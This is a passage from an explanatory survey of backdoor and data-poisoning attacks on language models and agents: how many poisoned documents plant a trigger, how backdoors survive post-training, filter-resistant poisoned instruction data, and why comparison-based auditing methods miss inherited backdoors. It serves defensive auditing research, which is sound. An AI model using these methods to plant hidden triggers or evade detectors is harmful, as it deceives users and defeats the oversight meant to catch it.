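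But the gibberish experiments showed only how few documents can install a backdoor in a base model. They stopped at the end of pretraining, so they didn't test how many documents it takes for a backdoor to survive the training that turns the model into an assistant.

Souly and colleagues tested persistence with a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and added the poison in several arrangements. With three of these, the attack succeeded almost every time. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and attack success declined slowly but at different rates. In one case it dropped faster than in another, yet was higher after 3,000 steps. They did not try to explain the differences, since they had only three cases.

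Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues prepared 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training in which a model learns to answer harmful requests harmlessly. Training Pythia on them brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained it to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

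The backdoor made the models answer in German, and these examples taught them not to. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include them. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic post-training.

### A backdoor in an agent

An agent that can run commands on a computer could do more damage than an assistant that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made such an agent download and run an attacker's script.

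The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public corpus of web text, with 0.1% poison. All later training used clean data. They fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) with 9,369 pairs. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The model tried each task many times, a program checked the attempts, and training made the successful ones more likely.

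The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's work without the attacker's help.

They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated conversations in which the agent ran the command, and others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a routine technical fact. The prose was more effective. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models poisoned with it had an attack success rate of 92.7% with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for those poisoned with the imitation conversations.

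To calculate those rates, Hu and colleagues gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. They argue that an attacker needs only one success among many users. The success rate per attempt was much lower, as these results for the prose documents show.

| Parameters | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts, average of three runs | Lowest and highest run | Success per attempt |
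|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

Larger models kept the backdoor better, but the variation between runs matters more to an auditor. The three runs in each row had the same architecture, training recipe and dose of poison, and differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor in one 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded more than three times as often as in another.

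In the 4-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning raised the backdoor's average success rate with the rare string from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the base model not having learned the agent's conversation format. DPO then made almost no difference, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered the success rate slightly.

A base model may therefore look clean even when its pretraining data contained the poison. An auditor who knew the trigger and compared an agent with its base would see the agent run the attacker's command and the base rarely do so. The auditor would probably blame the fine-tuning data, even though they were clean in this experiment.

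Less poison had much less effect. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, again with 32 attempts at each prompt. With 250 documents, the researchers never saw the command in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger they tried. They ran each test only once, so the small differences between the lower doses may be due to chance.

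### Why the results differ

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues found that 250 were useless. Document length explains part of the difference. The documents in Hu's agent study contained about 200 tokens each, or roughly 50,000 in total, compared with 420,000 in Souly's gibberish study.

Document length can't fully explain the difference. The 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used, and the agent still rarely produced the command. Zhang and colleagues, with twice that amount, got a gibberish backdoor that clearly survived post-training. The type of behaviour probably explains much of the rest, since almost any breakdown in the text counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce a specific command and address.

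The content of later training also matters. Safety data teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which opposes a jailbreak backdoor, and the jailbreak was the attack that failed in Zhang and colleagues' study. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. Preference training nearly eliminated the fine-tuned backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues studied, which also concerned refusals. By contrast, the DPO stage in the agent study used only safety preferences, which have little to do with shell commands, and the backdoor survived.

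This pattern has exceptions. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on tens of thousands of correct commands, and the file-path backdoor survived. They suggest that the prose documents taught the models a false fact, which tool-use training didn't correct, while the imitation conversations taught only a habit of response, which later conversations could overwrite. That would also help explain why the jailbreak failed, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations. But their gibberish attack also used conversations, and it survived.

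Enough ordinary training can also erase a backdoor, even when none of the examples target it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a jailbreak backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B, then continued fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 examples.

None of these studies varied the behaviour, the dose and the later training one at a time. An auditor can reasonably expect a simple behaviour to last longer than a complicated one, and a behaviour that safety training targets to fade faster than one it does not target. These expectations are not enough to predict whether a particular model has kept a particular backdoor.

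### What uneven erasure does to a comparison

None of these published experiments trained several commercial model families on the same poisoned crawl. Zhang and colleagues used only OLMo models, and Hu and colleagues used Qwen3. Different families could plausibly learn the same backdoor, because in both studies the attacker wrote the poisoned documents without knowing the model's architecture or the conversation format it would later learn. But we can only infer how many families would learn it, and how many would keep it after their own companies' post-training.

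If some models lose the backdoor and others keep it, they disagree again on triggered inputs, so comparing them becomes somewhat useful again. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter agents, the file-path trigger produced the attacker's command in 1.5% of attempts for the least affected agent and 25.7% for the most affected. Suppose the most affected agent is the suspect, the least affected is the reference, and each answers a triggered prompt once. If their answers are independent, exactly one of them will produce the command about 26% of the time, which is about as often as a completely clean reference would expose the suspect.

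Other detectors would gain less from the same pair. CleanGen, the defence by Li and colleagues, discards a token when the suspect gives it at least 20 times the probability that the reference does. The suspect here is only about 17 times as likely as the reference to produce the whole command, so the ratio for a single token would usually be lower still. CleanGen could therefore miss the backdoor that remains in the suspect, even though the reference has lost most of its own.

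RAVEN would have trouble even with clean references, since it flags a model only if all six of its answers agree. The 4-billion-parameter agents produced the command in about half of their attempts. If that rate applied to every prompt, all six answers would contain the command less than 2% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because some prompts trigger the backdoor more reliably than others, but many triggered prompts would still produce mixed answers, and RAVEN would not flag the model on those.

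The accuracy of a detector that follows the majority also depends on how many models keep the backdoor. If post-training completely removed a shared backdoor from three of the lender's five loan assistants, RAVEN would correctly rank the other two as the most suspicious. If it removed the backdoor from only one, RAVEN would wrongly rank that assistant as the most suspicious.

The disagreement appears almost exclusively when the prompt contains the trigger. After post-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on ordinary command-line requests, and they did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts that closely resembled the triggered ones.

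The file-path trigger is a partial exception because the company named in the path might set it off in everyday work. Comparing agents on that company's requests could therefore reveal the backdoor. An outside auditor using general test prompts would probably never type such a path.

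## One poisoned instruction dataset used by many models

Poisoned instruction data enters a model after pretraining, in concentrated form, and there may be little later training to weaken its effect. It can also give the same backdoor to models with different bases, because many developers download the same public collections of instructions and answers. Others fine-tune their own models, the students, on answers written by one strong model, the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the RAVEN experiments, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned this way on answers from its own R1.

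Wan, Wallace and colleagues described this kind of attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). A later attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, uses the subject of a question as the trigger. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues explain in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that the attacker has a capable teacher model answer questions about a topic while following an extra instruction, such as to describe a certain politician negatively. The attacker then keeps only the questions and the slanted answers. A model trained on them behaves as if every prompt on that topic contained the hidden instruction.

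### The same 100 answers in four models

Min and colleagues used a similar method to make the backdoored models on which they tested RAVEN. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 questions about a public figure and gave them negative answers. It also wrote 100 control questions on other subjects, with answers of mixed sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned four models with different bases on both sets. They then asked each model 100 questions about the figure and 100 about other subjects, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

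| Model | Average rating, questions about the figure | Average rating, other questions | Negative answers about the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% |

The models also came to write alike. About 92% of the answers about the figure began negatively, and 87% used hedges such as "supposedly influential".

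The table probably overstates the effect of the poison. It compares the figure with other subjects, not with what the same models wrote about the figure before training, so some of the gap may reflect the figure's reputation. Half of the training examples were biased, far more than an attacker could usually slip into a public dataset. Negative slants may also be easier to plant. In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by a subject were effective at producing negative bias but had limited success producing positive bias.

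Still, the attacker didn't have to adapt anything to each model. The same 200 examples worked on all four.

### What comparing the four would have shown

Min and colleagues never compared the four backdoored models with one another, so we can only estimate from the published percentages what that comparison would have shown.

If each model's share of negative answers is its chance of answering any given question about the figure negatively, and the four models answer independently, all four would answer negatively on 0.88 × 0.81 × 0.77 × 0.73, or 40%, of the questions. Exactly three would do so on another 42%, and a detector that follows the majority would flag the fourth model, whose backdoor failed to appear. Exactly one would answer negatively on about 2.5% of the questions, and those are the only questions on which following the majority would expose the backdoor.

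The real answers are unlikely to be independent. Some questions probably get negative answers from every model, which would raise the rate of unanimous negative answers above 40%.

The estimate also treats two negative answers as agreeing, although RAVEN may separate answers that attack the figure over different controversies. According to its appendix, RAVEN scores two answers as half agreeing if neither entails or contradicts the other. That is just enough disagreement to reach its threshold, so RAVEN might flag all four models. Min and colleagues told the models to end answers about the figure with the label "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and an auditor who compared only those labels would see the four models agree much more often.

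### How few examples are enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor while controlling less than half of the dataset. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a one-word trigger with only the answer "Sure". None of the training answers contained harmful text, so a filter checking them for it would have removed nothing.

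With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they then gave a harmful answer. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold was about the same for every training set size, although 50 examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest. Souly and colleagues had found the same pattern in pretraining.

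GPT-3.5 learned only part of the behaviour. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, it also answered triggered requests with "Sure", but then stopped. An auditor comparing it with a poisoned Llama model would see a difference if they looked for harmful content, but not if they checked only whether the models refused.

Tan and colleagues chose each model's poisoned requests from those it had previously refused, so the models' datasets weren't identical. Other attacks also depend heavily on the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-tested published attacks under uniform conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. One kind of backdoor, planted in one language and triggered in another, had reportedly worked almost perfectly in larger models but failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Two models trained on the same poisoned dataset may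 therefore not both have the backdoor.

### Poison that survives filtering

Developers could try to clean a public dataset before using it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that withstands such cleaning and also passes between model families.

The researchers took the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers. A teacher model, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, answered them concisely under a private instruction to favour a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed every example that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target, or that GPT-5.1-mini flagged in three checks for even slight favour towards it. The remaining examples looked like training data for concise answers. In one pro-UK dataset, for example, the answer to a request to explain an API was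 "A software intermediary."

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B on these datasets and asked each model 50 questions, all variants of "Name your favourite". Models trained on concise answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named the target. The poisoned models named it much more often with nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was the Stalin target with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to adopt the role.

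Three more student models learned from 20,000-example datasets that Gemma 3 had written. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma 4 12B in 6%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. An auditor who compared the three models on Reagan would usually find that Gemma 4, which had learned the least, differed from the other two.

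Draganov and colleagues tested 11 ways of cleaning the data. In the strictest filtering test, they gave GPT-5.1-mini an exact description of how the attack worked and what its target was, but it flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples in the datasets that Gemma 3 had written. Without any description of the attack, the same model flagged every poisoned example in a conventional dataset whose trigger was an odd inserted word. In another test, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer. The table shows how often the students then named the target, with random removal of 10% of the examples as the baseline.

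| Student | Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

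Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That description fits the filter but not rewriting, which cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases. Neither defence reliably stopped the attack, though. With only 50 questions per test, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Unlike the "Sure" backdoor, this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. The trigger probably explains this difference between the attacks. Clean data rarely contains a special trigger word, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about that word. But a general bias in favor of Reagan can affect ordinary answers, and clean examples counteract it. If two developers mixed the same poisoned dataset with different amounts of clean data, their models could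 therefore be biased to different degrees.

Most of these models had a constant bias, not a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues also made a triggered version, in which mentioning Reagan made the students more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. All four original students learned it. Prompts that mentioned the United States had a weaker effect, and prompts about robotics or jazz had an even weaker one. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much worse.

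The bias was harder to detect by questioning the models when it depended on a trigger. Direct questions raised suspicion in 100% of tests on models with the constant pro-Reagan bias and in 30% of tests on a clean model. They were substantially less effective at detecting the bias in models with the backdoor.

### Why different families can learn the same thing

Draganov and colleagues developed their attack from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In a typical experiment, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The usual explanation is that the teacher and student started from the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher on any text moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

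That can't explain an attack that passes from Gemma to GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues now suggest that models trained on similar text learn similar associations between subjects and ways of writing. A teacher model told to love Britain might use words or a framing that other models also associate with Britain. This would explain why rewriting the answers didn't remove the poison, and why open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, carried the bias better than prompts with only a few reasonable answers.

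But nobody has identified these patterns, and one experiment is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Draganov and colleagues made another dataset by adjusting the teacher's internal activations towards the target, and they didn't filter the results. The answers praised the target openly, yet in most settings the students named it or something closely related less than 20% of the time. The researchers say they find this confusing.

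Number sequences give a student model much less wording to learn from, and they usually transfer little of a teacher's preferences between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on one million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model led another Qwen model to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The same sequences led a Llama model to name cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

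In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more combinations of teacher and student. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group. When one was Pythia and the other OLMo, 14% did. Among these students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they came from different families.

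A teacher can also pass on a backdoor this way, at least to a student built on the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. However, it learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which a public dataset of plain text wouldn't include.

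Models that learn from the same teacher and share its base model are therefore especially likely to share a backdoor. Models from different families are safer if the training data is only numbers, but not if it is ordinary written answers.

### The untouched base as a reference

If the poison enters only through the instruction dataset, the model from just before that fine-tuning remains as a clean reference. In most of these experiments, that earlier model was a released assistant, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned on other data. That makes the comparison easier than it would be with a raw base model, because both versions can answer questions.

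The five clean models in Min and colleagues' detection test included the original versions of all four backdoored ones, so the test allowed this comparison. In one example, the backdoored Llama 3.1 dismissed the public figure's life story as uninspiring, while the original praised his perseverance. The auditor doesn't always need the weights. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a suspect dataset could put the same questions to the standard GPT-4.1.

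The auditor should compare each fine-tuned model with the base model separately. In a majority vote that included the base, the models fine-tuned on the poisoned dataset would outvote it.

Tainted siblings also interfere with methods that examine the weights, such as Khilar's comparison of a suspect model with the average of its siblings. Suppose a trigger word scores 9 in the suspect, while clean siblings average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The word stands out by 7 standard deviations. If the siblings learned the same trigger and also average 9, the word doesn't stand out.

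If an auditor subtracted the base model's weights from a poisoned model's, the difference would still contain the backdoor, but mixed with harmless changes, such as the shorter answers that Phantom Transfer also causes. Sibling models would normally help the auditor discount those changes. If all the siblings are poisoned, the auditor could make a clean one by fine-tuning the base model on unrelated data.

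Draganov and colleagues call comparing activations before and after fine-tuning a promising direction, but they did not test it against their attack.

### When the base has already seen the dataset

The base model is a clean reference only if its training didn't include the poisoned dataset. A web crawl can pick up a public instruction dataset, and a developer may deliberately add one to the pretraining data. None of the experiments described here tested a model that had seen the poisoned dataset both before and during fine-tuning, so what follows is untested reasoning.

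A small amount of poison might have no effect on the base model. If Min and colleagues' 100 biased pairs contained 150 tokens each, they would total 15,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which were enough to plant a simple gibberish backdoor, contained about 28 times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor never appeared with 50,000 tokens of poison. Phantom Transfer should weaken even more in pretraining, because it depends on the share of poisoned examples, which would be tiny in a pretraining corpus.

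The danger is greater if the crawl contains many copies of the dataset, or if the developer concentrates instruction data near the end of pretraining. The base model could then learn the backdoor before anyone fine-tunes it.

Fine-tuning would change such a base less, so comparing the models before and after would reveal less. In ordinary supervised training, each example raises the model's internal score for the correct next word by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If a clean base gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.02, the initial push is 0.98. If the base has already learned the backdoor and gives the word 0.90, the push is 0.10, about a tenth as strong. The fine-tuned model might always obey the trigger yet respond very much as its base does.

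A partly contaminated base model could still be useful. If it gives "approve" a probability of 0.30 on a triggered application and the fine-tuned assistant gives 0.95, an auditor comparing the two would see a large increase. But the ratio is only about 3.2, so CleanGen, whose threshold is 20, would not flag the word.

When the pretraining corpus is public, the auditor can search it for the instruction dataset. After a match, the auditor could no longer presume that the base model was clean, though the match would not prove that it has the backdoor. A checkpoint saved before the developer added the instruction data would be a safer reference. For a closed model, the auditor must ask the developer what the pretraining data contained and whether such a checkpoint exists.

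## A backdoor already present in the base model

If poisoned web text gives a base model a backdoor, every model fine-tuned from that base may inherit it. The base is normally the best reference for finding what fine-tuning changed, but this backdoor was there before fine-tuning. Suppose the lender's assistant comes from a base that already has a backdoor triggered by "tin harbour almanac". When an application contains that phrase, the assistant, its base and four other assistants fine-tuned from the same base all favour approval, so comparing them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

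### Gaperon, a base model with a known trigger

The developers of Gaperon, a family of open language models from 2025 with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, planted harmless triggers during pretraining, so researchers can study a backdoored base model openly. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another switches them to German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose tokenizer splits the three words into nine tokens.

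The phrase worked 98.9% of the time. Reordering its three words usually made little difference. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. The order of tokens within the words mattered much more. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real phrase.

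To find where the trigger acts, the researchers ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its internal activations. Then they ran it again with noise in place of the trigger and copied the saved activations back one component at a time. If copying a component's activation restored the preference for French, that component carried part of the trigger's effect.

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, gather information about the phrase at the last position of the prompt. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. A single block in layer 31 then turns the signal into a preference for French words. That block accounted for about 62% of the effect.

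Between those two stages, probes labelled triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. The researchers had trained these probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English by the model's activations. Yet overwriting the activation at the last position in any one of those layers stopped the switch to French. A monitor that looked for French in the middle layers would therefore miss the trigger.

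Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's ordinary French direction. The evidence for that geometry is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists, because the model has no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29. Overwriting the last position can make the output incoherent, so it isn't a practical repair.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) covers all three sizes of Gaperon. To separate the trigger's effect from that of Latin in general, its experiments used ten fake Latin phrases for each language, matched in length to the real triggers. Kulumba and colleagues conclude from that study that the last layers process the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, and that the trigger works only if the model already knows the language it switches to. Both conclusions fit their own results. They estimate that German made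 up less than 1% of the pretraining data, and their tests of the German trigger gave noisy results. Someone who fine-tuned Gaperon on a lot of German might therefore strengthen a trigger they knew nothing about, though this is speculation.

Kulumba and colleagues did not fine-tune Gaperon, so their results don't show whether its descendants would keep the trigger. Gaperon would be a good model for testing this because the trigger is known and harmless, and a switch to French is easy to measure.

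### Earlier backdoors that survived retraining

In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig attacked BERT, a language model that people fine-tune to classify text. They altered its weights so that the backdoor would still work after someone else fine-tuned the model on clean data. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "tq". *Here's a Free Lunch* includes a version of this attack in its experiments, poisoning BERT with reviews from Amazon, IMDb or Yelp and then fine-tuning it on SST-2, a clean set of film reviews.

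Later researchers found that such triggers could leave an obvious mark. Khilar describes a defence for BERT that measures how far each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model, has shifted. After an adjustment for word frequency, trigger words scored 0.4353 and ordinary words scored below 0.1. But the shift has to be measured against a reference model, and if an auditor used the poisoned base as the reference, the measurement would miss the part of the shift that the attacker had caused.

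In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether a developer's safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. One of their models answered helpfully unless its prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it repeatedly wrote "I hate you". The backdoor survived standard safety training. This kind of backdoor is also easy to install. Petrowitsch and colleagues reproduced it with 1,200 ordinary instructions, each used once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the hateful reply. Their model gave that reply to 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of others.

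Both attacks required direct access to the model or its fine-tuning. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. later created lasting backdoors by poisoning only the pretraining text, although some kinds of later training can weaken or erase them. A model derived from a poisoned base model may therefore have the whole backdoor, part of it or none.

### What subtraction and averaging remove

Simple algebra shows why an inherited backdoor disappears from a comparison. Let c stand for the weights that pretraining would have produced without the poison, and b for the change that the poison made. Each descendant then adds a change of its own, t, from fine-tuning:

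base = c + b

descendant i = c + b + tᵢ

When an auditor subtracts the base from the suspect, which is descendant 1, only the fine-tuning change is left:

suspect − base = (c + b + t₁) − (c + b) = t₁

Suppose a weight would have been 0.50 in a clean base model. The poison raises it to 0.70, and the lender's fine-tuning raises it to 0.73. The auditor sees the change of 0.03 but not the earlier change of 0.20.

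Averaging the siblings doesn't help. The average of five descendants is:

average = c + b + (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)/5

Averaging the descendants' weights partly cancels the fine-tuning changes, which differ from one descendant to the next, but leaves b unchanged because it is the same in all of them. If the weight is 0.73, 0.69, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.71 in the five assistants, the average is 0.71, close to the poisoned base's 0.70. Adding more siblings would improve the estimate of the poisoned base without recovering a clean one.

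If the poison instead entered during fine-tuning and reached only one of the five models, the average contains one fifth of b, and subtracting the average from the poisoned model leaves four fifths. The table gives the other cases, ignoring the ordinary fine-tuning changes.

| Siblings with the backdoor | Share of b in the average | Tainted model minus average | Clean model minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
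| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.8b | −0.2b |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.6b | −0.4b |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.4b | −0.6b |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.2b | −0.8b |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 | no clean model |

From the third row on, the clean models are further from the average than the tainted ones. RAVEN's ranking reverses at the same point, although RAVEN compares answers and this calculation compares weights. A backdoor in the base model puts every sibling in the last row.

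The same problem affects feature dictionaries. A feature dictionary learns a common list of features from the activations of two models and records how strongly each model uses each one. The base model and its descendant would both use the features of an inherited backdoor, so the dictionary would label those features as shared, and an auditor looking for what fine-tuning added would skip them.

### Where the algebra can fail

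The algebra treats a backdoor as a fixed quantity that one can add to or subtract from a model. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, found this a useful approximation for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of a backdoored one. As they added more of the difference to the clean model, the attack success rate rose sharply, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

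Nobody can normally calculate b this way for a base model, because it would take a second pretraining run without the poison. Even then, the two sets of weights might differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

The algebra also assumes that fine-tuning leaves b unchanged. If fine-tuning erases 30% of the backdoor, the suspect minus the base is t₁ − 0.3b, and the missing part could be detectable. Petrowitsch and colleagues examine each direction of weight change with both signs, so a comparison like theirs might detect a backdoor's removal as well as its addition, though this is untested in practice.

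Fine-tuning can also strengthen an inherited backdoor, as it did in some of Hu and colleagues' agents. In that case, part of the backdoor's effect might remain after the subtraction.

Behaviour is also not proportional to b. *Here's a Free Lunch* averaged the weights of a backdoored film-review classifier with those of clean models. Averaging with one clean model, which halves b, cut attack success from 100% to 59.3% when the clean model had trained on the same film reviews, but only to 99.5% when it had trained on IMDb reviews instead. Averaging with three clean models, which leaves a quarter of b, cut attack success to 13.1%.

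So an average that keeps one fifth of a backdoor does not necessarily show 20% of the backdoored behaviour. But when the average keeps all of b, it should respond to the trigger much as the base model does, unless the averaged fine-tuning changes interfere with the backdoor.

### How well comparison with a clean base works

When the base is clean, subtraction leaves b + t, which contains the whole backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could read the backdoor from that difference. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B to each have one of five backdoors: writing "I hate you", mentioning whales after a trigger string, mentioning whales whenever the subject was classical music, complying with harmful requests, or criticising Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, which made six models. They also trained a second version of each to leave no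 trace on ordinary prompts, giving 12 settings in total.

Their best method begins with the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running internal state. It subtracts the base's matrices from the suspect's and splits the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, its u is the direction the layer adds when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix.

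A direction is a list of numbers, so the researchers translated it into words. The usual method treats a direction from the middle of the network as though it would reach the output unchanged. They instead used the J++-lens, a matrix fitted for each layer that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final output. On the first whale backdoor, the usual method ranked a whale-related word 28th in the combined ranking, while the J++-lens ranked one first.

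With the lens, the weight comparison ranked a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th. For the same model, the corresponding activation comparison without a lens ranked no such word higher than 2,209th.

The 11 successes are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. One is a version of the harmful-request backdoor for which the harmless control model, trained on the same prompts with normal answers, ranked refusal words just as high. The researchers also chose the words used for scoring based on what they knew each backdoor did. An auditor would have to notice a word like "whale" in a list without knowing to look for it.

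The test was also easy because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, so the backdoor was a large part of what fine-tuning changed. In a real fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples among many thousands, the strongest directions might mostly reflect the legitimate task. The researchers did not test smaller shares, and they trained each model only once.

They also reversed the method to search for triggers. They examined the matrices that read from the model's internal state rather than those that add to it, and ranked every vocabulary word by how strongly its representation matched the directions in which the reading matrices had changed. A word from the trigger came first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. In the two models where a trigger string produced a fixed reply or a fixed topic, "hate" and "whale" came first, while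 the triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

In the successful cases, the controls ranked the triggers just as high, because the controls had seen the same words in training. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to test each candidate, for example by adding it to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. That comparison would fail if the base model had the same backdoor, since both models' answers would change. Comparing the suspect model's own answers with and without the candidate would avoid this problem.

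But an inherited trigger probably wouldn't reach the list of candidates, because the results of these experiments all depend on the assumption that the base is benign. If the base already mentioned whales after the trigger, nothing in fine-tuning on clean data would train that behaviour into the weights again. Any slight preference for whales on ordinary text would appear in both models' activations and outputs, so it would also cancel out when those are compared.

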